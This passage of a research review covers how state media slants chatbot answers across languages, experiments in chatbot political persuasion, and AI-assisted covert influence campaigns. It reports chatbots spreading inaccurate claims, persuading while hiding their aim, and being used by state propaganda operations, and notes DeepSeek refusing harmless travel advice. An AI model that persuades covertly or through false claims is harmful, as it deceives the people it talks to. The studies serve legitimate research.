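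This result shows that state media can cause a slant, but it probably overstates the size of the effect in commercial models. The text a model is trained on last influences it most, and here that text came from state media. In ordinary training, the same articles would be mixed with billions of other documents.

### Answers in Chinese and in other languages

If state media influences commercial models in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each had come from. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it 53 per cent of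 the time, which is no better than chance.

The researchers then used language models as judges to test more questions. GPT-4o's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese in 84 per cent of comparisons, and Claude Opus's in 88 per cent. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. This difference suggests that the results don't just reflect Chinese speakers being more polite about governments, since that should have made answers about all of these countries more favourable.

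The percentages show how often one answer was more favourable than the other, but not by how much. If the Chinese version in each of 100 pairs differed only by one added, mildly approving adjective, a careful judge would rate it more favourable every time, even though few readers would notice the difference.

The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and the result was the same. The team also found that when Chinese-language users of ChatGPT raised political subjects, half of their requests were for text, such as a school essay or work document, and only 30 per cent were for information or an opinion. Chen and Yang's students did not seek out political news, but a student may well absorb a chatbot's account of politics while getting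 help with homework.

For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of their national language's speakers. They asked about 134 questions per country, each in both that language and English. The less freedom the press had, the more the answers in the local language tended to favour the country's government. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

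This is only a correlation. People in countries without a free press may also write more cautiously online, or may really think better of their leaders. The pattern held with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, and it disappeared when the questions were about China or the United States instead of the country where people speak the language. These checks make a general effect of language unlikely, but they cannot show how much of the pattern comes from the state's own articles and how much from the caution of everyone else who writes under its rules.

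### The same tests on newer models

The *Nature* paper spent nearly a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, companies had essentially retired the models in it. The researchers therefore repeated their tests on newer ones, as they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. Their updated *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

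DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English when compared with other models answering in the same language. Its Chinese answers were more favourable than its English ones in only 59 per cent of comparisons, which could misleadingly place it among the least slanted models. The difference was small because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. Comparing a model's answers in two languages can reveal a slant only if it is stronger in one of them.

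The new tests also leave out every question that a model refused in either language. In the original study, a refusal usually lost to an answer, which could make a model look more critical than it was. Leaving refusals out solves that problem but may remove the most sensitive questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 per cent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.8 per cent, so their results cover only about three-quarters of the test. In the *Cross-National Audit*, which repeats the comparison of 37 countries and finds the same pattern, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 per cent.

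All six judges in the *Model Audit* were language models, and four were also among the models being tested. Judges that share the slant they are supposed to detect may underestimate it. In the original study, human judges reached much the same result as the models, which is some reassurance.

### Control by rule and control by training data

A government can control chatbots in two different ways, through rules and through training data. Rules tell a company what its chatbot must not say, and users usually see the effect as a refusal to answer. The rules bind only companies within the government's reach, although a foreign business that builds a product on a Chinese model may inherit its restrictions. Training data changes what a model says when it does answer. Users are unlikely to notice the resulting slant, because the chatbot does not tell them that a sentence came from a government script.

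Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that researchers have evidence that Chinese models subtly promote Beijing's views as well as refuse to discuss certain subjects. A slant in a Chinese model could come from its training data, from the company's later adjustments or from both, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Training data is a better explanation for such a slant in an American model, because instructions from Beijing are an unlikely cause.

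A government can influence training data without intending to. The researchers found no evidence that China or any other state had published its news in order to influence chatbots, and most of the articles were meant for human readers. State media has an advantage because it is free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data. Now that the effect is publicly known, governments have a reason to exploit it, and some Russian websites already seem to exist mainly to get their content into chatbots.

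Neither kind of control is the feedback loop that Chollet and Russell described, because the chatbots in these studies did not measure how a user reacted or choose their next answer to change that user's mind. A slant that comes from training data is the same for everyone who asks the same question in the same language, so it is closer to state radio than to a message designed for one person.

### The missing measurement of opinion

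All three chatbot studies measured the models' answers, but not whether the people who read them came to know less, trust the government more or give up plans to organise. Experiments elsewhere show that chatbots can change opinions, but those experiments were usually designed to persuade. A slightly favourable sentence in a school essay might have no effect, or it might matter a great deal if millions of people read similar sentences for years.

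An experiment modelled on Chen and Yang's could test how a censored chatbot affects its users' political knowledge and opinions. A researcher could randomly give Chinese students one of two chatbots for a year, identical except that one refuses political questions and repeats official phrases while the other answers political questions fully. The researcher would then test what the students knew about censored events and use a list experiment to measure their trust in the government. Comparison with a third group without a chatbot would show whether the restricted one changed opinions or left them as existing censorship had shaped them.

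The results could go either way. Chen and Yang found that students who had access to foreign news still did not look for it, so people might ask even the open chatbot few political questions. But a chatbot can bring up politics in answer to a question about history or travel, which a blocked newspaper cannot do. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because an inscription praising Mao Zedong is nearby. Nobody has measured what people lose when a chatbot refuses to answer questions about their own government.

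## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

Researchers, mostly in Britain and North America, have run large experiments in which chatbots try to change people's political opinions. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to testing the third step of the 1984 argument, in which a system uses feedback to tailor its messages.

### What the experiments measure

Most of the experiments follow the same plan. Adults paid to take part in online research read a statement about a policy and rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. They then exchange messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement, and rate their agreement again. The control group answers the same questions without a persuasive conversation or, in the stricter experiments, after talking to a chatbot about a neutral subject such as recycling.

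The average change on this scale doesn't measure how many people changed sides. If 100 people start at 30 and all end at 40, the average rises by 10 points, but they are all still opposed. The average also rises by 10 points if 20 people move from 30 to 80 and the rest stay at 30.

### What made chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points. The researchers then varied the chatbots to see what increased the effect:

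| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A second model picks each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks each reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
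| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the gap in persuasiveness between them must come mostly from what OpenAI did after the basic training. That gap was larger than the gain the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power.

The second model in the table is the nearest thing in these experiments to Russell's feedback loop. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train it to predict, from the text, how far a participant's opinion had moved. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a free model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

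The feedback here was a change of opinion, whereas Russell described feedback from clicks and reading times. But measuring that change relied on participants answering honestly. Where people fear the state, the second model might learn only which replies make them claim to agree. The AI Security Institute does not release most of the transcripts from its later experiments, partly because anyone who had both the transcripts and the participants' answers could also train a persuasive model.

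Giving the chatbot information about the user made the least difference. Some chatbots received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some used models trained on nine further facts, such as age and party. On average this added 0.43 points, less than a twentieth of the usual effect, which is consistent with earlier tests of microtargeting. A chatbot without this information could still respond to what the person wrote, so the comparison measures only the effect of having the information in advance.

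Surveillance would supply chatbots with personal information about the people they try to persuade, but the chatbots in these experiments were almost as persuasive without it. Years of someone's private messages might help more than the nine facts and a paragraph used here, though the experiments give little reason to expect that.

### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight styles of argument. Chatbots told to offer facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two methods that psychologists and campaigners recommend did worse than that basic instruction: appealing to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out and listens to the other person's experiences.

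The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested.

The claims did not have to be true to be persuasive. A model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81 per cent of all the claims accurate. But only 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent otherwise, apparently because it had begun to run out of accurate claims to make. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings could move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

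However, lying does not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and its arguments no more convincing. A propagandist may therefore succeed by using many true facts that support the same conclusion, which would also be harder for a fact-checker to object to.

### Voters during real elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on whether chatbots can also change which candidate people prefer, run during the 2024 American presidential campaign and the 2025 Canadian and Polish campaigns. Each voter talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point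 scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters moved about 10 points towards the candidate they had opposed.

These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements, and they contrast with Kalla and Broockman's estimate that campaign contact has no effect on how Americans vote in general elections. The shift was smaller in the United States, as one would expect if people who already know a lot about the candidates are harder to persuade. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

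The chatbots again relied mainly on factual claims, and they made mistakes even when told to be truthful. Chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more mistakes. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how much of the effect would appear in an ordinary campaign. That knowledge might have made them more guarded, but they had also agreed to listen, which most voters never do.

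### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots are more persuasive than skilled people, which would give them an advantage beyond being cheap. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who exchanged messages about one of ten British policies with either a person or a chatbot, without being told which.

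The researchers gave the human persuaders considerable help. They held a tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth back. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the ten policies, and paid them for about eight hours of research. The best persuader in each of the expert groups won £1,000. The chatbots moved opinion by about 13 points, and every group of people did worse:

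| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | Chatbots' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Of participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. None of the 275 people in the main comparison was reliably more persuasive than the chatbots.

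Forty-three debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the chatbot that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount. They were still 4.1 points behind the chatbots in the same experiment.

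The chatbots lost their lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited both their speed and the length of their messages. An unrestricted chatbot replied within a second, in messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write just over 50 words. When the chatbots were held to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the measured difference in persuasiveness was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way.

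This is strong evidence that the advantage comes from how much a chatbot can write, since the same models with the same instructions lost it when restricted. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. But the experiment did not vary the number of claims alone. People also enjoyed the slower chatbots less and felt less understood by them, although those ratings fell only about half as much as their ratings of the arguments.

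Participants could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up. They felt they had learned a lot just as often from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The experiment compared the chatbot with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the chatbot by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers had to type to strangers, so this doesn't show that a chatbot would raise more than a canvasser at someone's front door.

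### How long the effect lasts

Chollet's argument depended on the human mind being static, so that each small push would add to the last. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues obtained new answers about policies from 2,782 participants in their contest with the experts, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

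The small effect that remained is evidence that at least some people really did change their opinions, because a participant who only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to give the same answer most of a year later. But most of the change wore off, and nobody in these experiments heard the arguments again in the meantime.

### Signing a petition

A government may care more about what people do than about what they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on everything from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to give their name and email address to the organisation behind the petition. The chatbots in the experiment had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade people.

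In the first experiment, talking to one of these chatbots made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a neutral conversation did. In the second, which used newer models and different strategies, the difference was 19.7 points. Both figures are differences in the share of people who signed, not in positions on a scale, so the second means about 20 extra signatures for every 100 conversations.

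Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a chatbot changed opinions and how much it increased signatures, either across the 15 versions in the first experiment or across the eight strategies in the second. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. A chatbot that could mix all the strategies, such as asking people to plan when they would act or to imagine regretting it if they did not, added 23.7 points. With so few versions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation, but a strong one is unlikely.

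The chatbots changed opinion mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. The chatbots were prompting people to act on views they already held, much as Facebook's reminder to vote did in 2010.

This method would suit a government that wants its supporters to report their neighbours or attend a rally, because it doesn't have to change anyone's opinions. It would suit the opposition just as well. One of the petitions opposed police use of face recognition, and King, Pan and Roberts found that Chinese censors worry most about messages that help people act together. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk in Britain. The experiments do not show that a chatbot could persuade people to sign where they might lose their job for it.

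### The price of getting people to listen

The main objection to all these results is that the participants were paid to listen. In the contest with the experts, conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long discussing housing policy with a chatbot that contacted them uninvited. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to include the cost of getting people's attention.

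The first experiments compared chatbots with videos, including real campaign advertisements, and found them about equally persuasive. In the experiment with a follow-up, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The share in favour rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

The cost of persuading one person is the cost of reaching someone divided by the chance that reaching them changes their mind. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of reaching someone with a chatbot by running advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to one. The advertisements cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added about 5 cents per conversation, bringing the total to $3.68. If 5 per cent of those people change their minds, each change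 costs about $74.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Share who change their minds | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, found through an advertisement | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertisement plus a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey website | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

Nearly all the cost of a conversation goes on finding someone willing to talk. If the model cost nothing to run, the $74 would fall only to $73. Better arguments would help more, but only with people who are willing to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, just 73 wrote more than one message, so even a chatbot that convinced all 73 would have changed the minds of fewer than 1 per cent of those who saw it.

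The comparison with video is much less certain than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues assumed that a video would have only 1 per cent of its experimental effect in real life, where people look away, but that a chatbot would keep all of its effect. Of the 12 experts they asked, the lowest guess for video was 1 per cent and the middle guess was 14 per cent. At 14 per cent, persuading one person by video would cost about $7, far less than with any of the chatbots. They chose the low figure to be cautious about video, and they acknowledge that they may have overstated the effect of chatbots. They also call each persuaded person a vote, although they measured opinions about college fees.

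### If the state controls the chatbot or the school

A state that controls the chatbot people already use for homework or travel plans does not have to advertise to reach them, so its only cost in this calculation is the 5 cents to run the model for each conversation. If 5 per cent of users still changed their minds, the cost per person persuaded would fall from $74 to $1. One such conversation with each of 50 million adults would cost $2.5 million and change the minds of 2.5 million people, at least for a few weeks.

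That assumes people would read as attentively as participants in an experiment, which is doubtful. Someone who wants a train timetable may ignore a paragraph about the government's achievements, or learn to distrust the chatbot. If the effect were a hundredth as large, as Chen and colleagues assumed for video, the cost per person persuaded would again be $100, and the whole programme would persuade 25,000 people.

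In the experiment on college fees, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human, so people do not seem to object to being persuaded by a machine. But participants in these experiments were never told that the chatbot worked for a government they distrusted, which is the warning that matters most to the 1984 argument.

A school also provides attention, because pupils have to be there and do the work. Voigtländer and Voth thought schooling was probably the Nazis' most effective propaganda channel, and it gave the whole class the same lesson. A chatbot tutor could answer each child's doubts individually. It could also repeat its arguments for years, which might make up for how quickly their effect fades.

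If each conversation moved a pupil by 13 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift survived until the next one a month later, the total would reach 18.2 points after the second conversation. After several more, it would level off at nearly 22 points just after each conversation and nearly 9 just before the next. This is a large change, but it would fade if the conversations ended. Later conversations might also have less effect than the first, since the pupil would have heard the arguments before. The experiments included only adults, and children may be easier to persuade or may stay persuaded for longer.

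### Rival persuaders

The experiments also gave each participant arguments for only one side of an issue. Suppose a government's chatbot wins over 50 people in every 1,000 it talks to, and the opposition's chatbot wins back the same number. If both talk to everyone, their effects roughly cancel out. If the opposition's chatbot reaches only one person in ten, it wins back 5 people in every 1,000 and the government keeps the other 45, even though the two chatbots are equally persuasive.

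Exposure therefore matters even more when a government has rivals. An opposition group could probably argue as persuasively as the government, since a free model on a laptop, with the right help, did about as well as a leading commercial one. But the group would reach fewer people if the government controlled the phones, app stores and schools. The Nazis benefited from a monopoly over the message for the same reason.

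In a freer country, the advantage might go to whoever can pay for the best models, or to the companies that make them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides have equal access, a company can influence the result by deciding which positions its models will argue for. They also think that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. Which of these happens depends on who can reach an audience, and the experiments didn't test this because they supplied an audience for every persuader.

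### Why a ruler might prefer a divided public

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that a government which needs majority support may do better to keep the public evenly split. Goldstein, by contrast, assumed that a state able to shape opinion would make everyone agree.

The model begins with one ruling group, which Kunievsky calls an elite, choosing between two policies. In each period, events determine which policy the elite wants, and it cannot be sure which it will want next. The elite can adopt a policy only if at least half the public supports it. It can pay to change that support, but the cost rises faster than the size of the change, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10.

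Suppose that the cost in millions of dollars is the square of the number of points. A government wants to raise defence spending this year, and 70 per cent of the public agrees. There is an even chance that next year it will want to cut spending instead, and getting its way is worth more to it than any of the sums below. It has two options:

- It can leave opinion alone. If it changes its mind, it must move 20 points to reach an even split, which costs $400 million. With an even chance of needing to, the expected cost is $200 million.
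- It can spend $100 million this year to lower support to 60 per cent. It still has its majority, and changing course next year would cost another $100 million. The expected total is $150 million.

Kunievsky proves that, under his assumptions, a single elite either leaves public opinion where it is or moves it closer to an even split, where a small push in either direction can create a majority. A government can therefore save money by campaigning against a policy that it supports and the public already likes. When persuasion gets cheaper, the elite moves opinion faster and intervenes in more situations. Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean only this even split, so the two halves need not hold extreme views or hate each other.

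The result changes when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly split public is then a risk for the elite in office, because its rival can win the public over just as cheaply. The elite in office may therefore push opinion so far to one side that its rival will not pay to bring it back. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-lock" regions.

With the same costs as before, suppose the rival values getting its way at $225 million. It would pay to move opinion by up to 15 points, so support of 65 per cent is enough to deter it. If persuasion becomes four times cheaper, the rival would pay to move opinion by up to 30 points, and the group in office needs 80 per cent. With two elites, then, cheaper persuasion can lead to more agreement. But if it becomes so cheap that the rival could overturn even unanimous support, both elites in Kunievsky's simulations go back to keeping the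 public evenly split.

The model does not apply well to a dictator who can act without a majority. He might still want the uniform opinion that Goldstein described, because it would leave nobody to organise against him. Orwell's Party could also change its policy without dividing anyone first. When Oceania switches enemies in the middle of a speech, the crowd switches too, as if persuasion took no effort.

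Kunievsky offers no evidence that any government has behaved in this way. His model also assumes that opinion stays where an elite has put it until someone pays to move it again, but in the experiments the chatbots' effect on opinion fell by about 85 per cent within a year without anyone paying to reverse it. If a government spent $100 million to lower support from 70 to 60 per cent, support might be back near 70 by the time the government wanted to change course.

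## Covert influence campaigns run by states

In a covert influence campaign, a state tries to sway opinion while hiding who is speaking. Unlike the chatbot experiments, which paid people to listen, the state has to find its own audience, usually on platforms that are trying to remove its accounts.

Reports on these campaigns measure three things. Activity is what a campaign produces, such as posts, articles and fake accounts. Reach is how many people receive its messages, and effect is whether those people then think or act differently. A campaign might publish 10,000 posts, of which 500 people read one and two change their minds. All three figures would be accurate, but the number of posts is the easiest to find and the most likely to make the headlines.

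### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg, closely linked to the Russian government, whose employees posed on social media as Americans, including black activists, Texan patriots and Tennessee Republicans. They posted about race, immigration and electoral fraud. US investigators concluded that they wanted to help Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election and to deepen political divisions. In May 2016, the agency used two Facebook pages to announce a protest and a counter-protest outside the same Islamic centre in Houston, and a few dozen people turned up.

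Facebook estimated that 126 million users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that at least 32 million American Twitter users could have seen such content in the eight months before the 2016 election. Both figures include anyone who might have seen even one post.

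Eady and colleagues studied 1,496 Americans who had agreed to let researchers link their survey answers to their Twitter accounts. They collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and used Twitter's list of the agency's accounts to identify its posts. In the last month of the campaign, respondents could have seen an average of 4 posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

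Even that average is misleading, because 1 per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the typical respondent received none of the agency's posts that month. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents. The campaign mostly reached people who already supported Trump.

To measure the posts' effect, the researchers compared each person's answers in April 2016 with their answers just before the election. People who had received more of the agency's posts had not moved towards Trump's positions on eight issues, did not see the candidates as further apart, and were no more likely to switch to Trump. The best estimate was that the posts reduced his support among respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

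Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a gain of 0.78 points among them, the top of that range, would be about 0.16 points in the whole electorate. Even if all those votes came from Hillary Clinton, the gap between the candidates would change by about a third of a point, which is less than the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin.

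### What the study could have missed

Exposure to the posts was not randomly assigned. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones removes the influence of fixed characteristics such as age, but people who were becoming more favourable to Trump that summer may also have started following accounts that shared the agency's posts. That would make the posts look more effective than they were, so it is unlikely to explain why no effect was found.

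The concentration of exposure is a bigger problem. One per cent of 1,496 people is 15, so the study's evidence on very heavy exposure comes from about 15 people, most of whom probably already agreed with the posts. Eady and colleagues accept that the result could have been different if the posts had reached a different group. The agency had also been posting about American politics for more than a year before the first survey, so any earlier effect would count as part of a person's starting opinion.

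The study covers one platform and does not measure the effect of images and videos. It also leaves out Russia's other operation that year, in which military intelligence officers stole Democratic Party emails and had them published. Newspapers and television reported on those emails for weeks, so they reached far more undecided voters than the tweets did.

Eady and colleagues also raise the possibility, which their data could not test, that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked and that their elections therefore could not be trusted. If so, exaggerated reports of Russian influence would have helped the agency undermine that trust.

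### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

The Internet Research Agency had to pay people to write in passable English. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could replace them. In a survey experiment, articles written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, persuaded Americans to agree with propaganda claims. When a person improved the instructions or picked the best results, the articles could be as persuasive as the original foreign propaganda.

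*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines the same change in a real campaign. DC Weekly, part of a Russian operation, posed as an American news site with invented journalists. It copied articles from other websites almost word for word until September 2023, when it began using OpenAI's software to rewrite them. The date is known because some articles still contained notes from the model, including one that said the text favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed.

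The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in an earlier busy period, a baseline chosen because output had dropped in the two months just before the change. The articles also covered more subjects, since the site had previously copied partisan reports to get its slant, and the software could now add that slant to mainstream ones. Discussion of guns and crime increased even after the researchers adjusted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

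More output did not make the articles less convincing. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine from before and after the change. Both sets raised agreement with the article's main claim by similar amounts, and readers found the site equally credible. The study did measure an effect on readers, but only among people asked to read an article, and only immediately afterwards.

At least one of the site's stories, the false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, reached a real audience. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The rewritten news was probably there mainly to make invented stories like this one seem to come from a genuine newspaper. AI made this disguise easier to produce, but nobody knows how much the disguise helped the yacht story spread.

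### GoLaxy's plans and its known campaigns

Internal papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a system much closer to Russell's feedback loop. Vanderbilt University released an archive of the papers in 2025, Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*. The "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, would follow public debates, build profiles of individual users and produce messages aimed at them.

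The New York Times reviewed the documents and interviewed current and former American officials for *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). The table separates the work described in the documents from what is known about its results.

| Target | What GoLaxy did, according to the documents | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, over the 2020 security law | Identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages playing down opposition | No measurement |
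| Opinion on China's covid policy | Used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of it | Public opposition later forced a change of policy |
| Taiwan's 2024 election | Recommended messages that exploited divisions among voters | The party Beijing opposed stayed in power, but weaker; experts disagree about GoLaxy's part |
| United States | Collected profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and thousands of other people | Former officials saw no sign of a campaign |

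The two Vanderbilt researchers drew a stronger conclusion than The New York Times's reporters did. They wrote that AI-driven propaganda was already "operational", and in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* they describe fake people who adapt to the individual they are talking to. The Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to write and distribute propaganda automatically. The company had good reason to impress its clients, and most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before the DeepSeek models that GoLaxy now uses existed in their current form.

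GoLaxy denies building a bot network and says it is independent of the government. Defense One (2025) says there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company, although former officials told the New York Times that American spy agencies had confirmed GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence.

*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund, places the company in a large industry that mainly serves customers inside China. Since 2016, a central directive has made government bodies at every level respond promptly to online criticism, so courts, hospitals and tax offices buy software to monitor it. Many companies compete for this work, and none dominates. The industry is therefore less centralised than the unified command in the fourth step of the 1984 argument, although all the suppliers serve the same party.

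The industry also still depends on people. Much of its "smart" commenting software helps managers assign tasks to human commentators and check that they are done. Ohlberg found that fully automatic systems were still largely in testing, and that the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage. She expects generative AI to help most with foreign audiences, because Chinese agencies have few staff who write foreign languages well.

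### What AI companies have found

AI companies see how some campaigns are run because the operators use the companies' chatbots. Two OpenAI reports from 2026, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), describe accounts that the company banned and what its investigators then found on social media.

| Campaign | Likely origin | Reach that OpenAI observed |
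|---|---|---|
| Comments for the Rybar network | Russia | From 57 to more than 150,000 views for posts made in one batch |
| Articles on African politics, many by an apparently invented academic | Russia | Few followers on social media, but articles appeared on African news sites |
| Posts against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister | China | Single-digit views for videos; at most 108 for a cartoon |
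| Comments against American data centres and tariffs | China | Little or no engagement |

The Rybar batch is the most informative, because one request to ChatGPT produced all the posts. The account whose post got the most views had over 600,000 followers, and the one with the fewest views had 827. OpenAI concluded that the size of the audience mattered more than the use of AI. The posts weren't identical, so this was not an experiment, but a more than 2,000-fold difference in views is hard to attribute to wording.

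OpenAI rates most of these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a message spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. The African articles reached the low end of Category 4 because news sites carried them, while the campaign against data centres stayed in Category 1. A high rating would not show that anyone had changed their mind.

The operators of the data-centre campaign planned to keep testing subjects, formats and audiences on Facebook. Such testing is a slow, manual way to tailor messages using feedback. The campaign had attracted no visible following when OpenAI banned the accounts.

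Other companies describe similar activity. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of the use of its Gemini models by influence operators it had identified. In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a commercial service that ran more than 100 political personas for several clients. The service used Claude to write the personas' comments and to choose when each one should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

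The most recent case is from August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel.

These reports cover only the operators whom the companies caught. A careful state can run an open model on its own computers, and OpenAI found references to Chinese police doing so with DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI also has an interest in how people see these campaigns, some of which attacked the company or the data centres it needs. Its finding that they achieved very little is more believable because a bigger threat would have made a better argument for its policies.

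### Silencing critics and asking for monitoring tools

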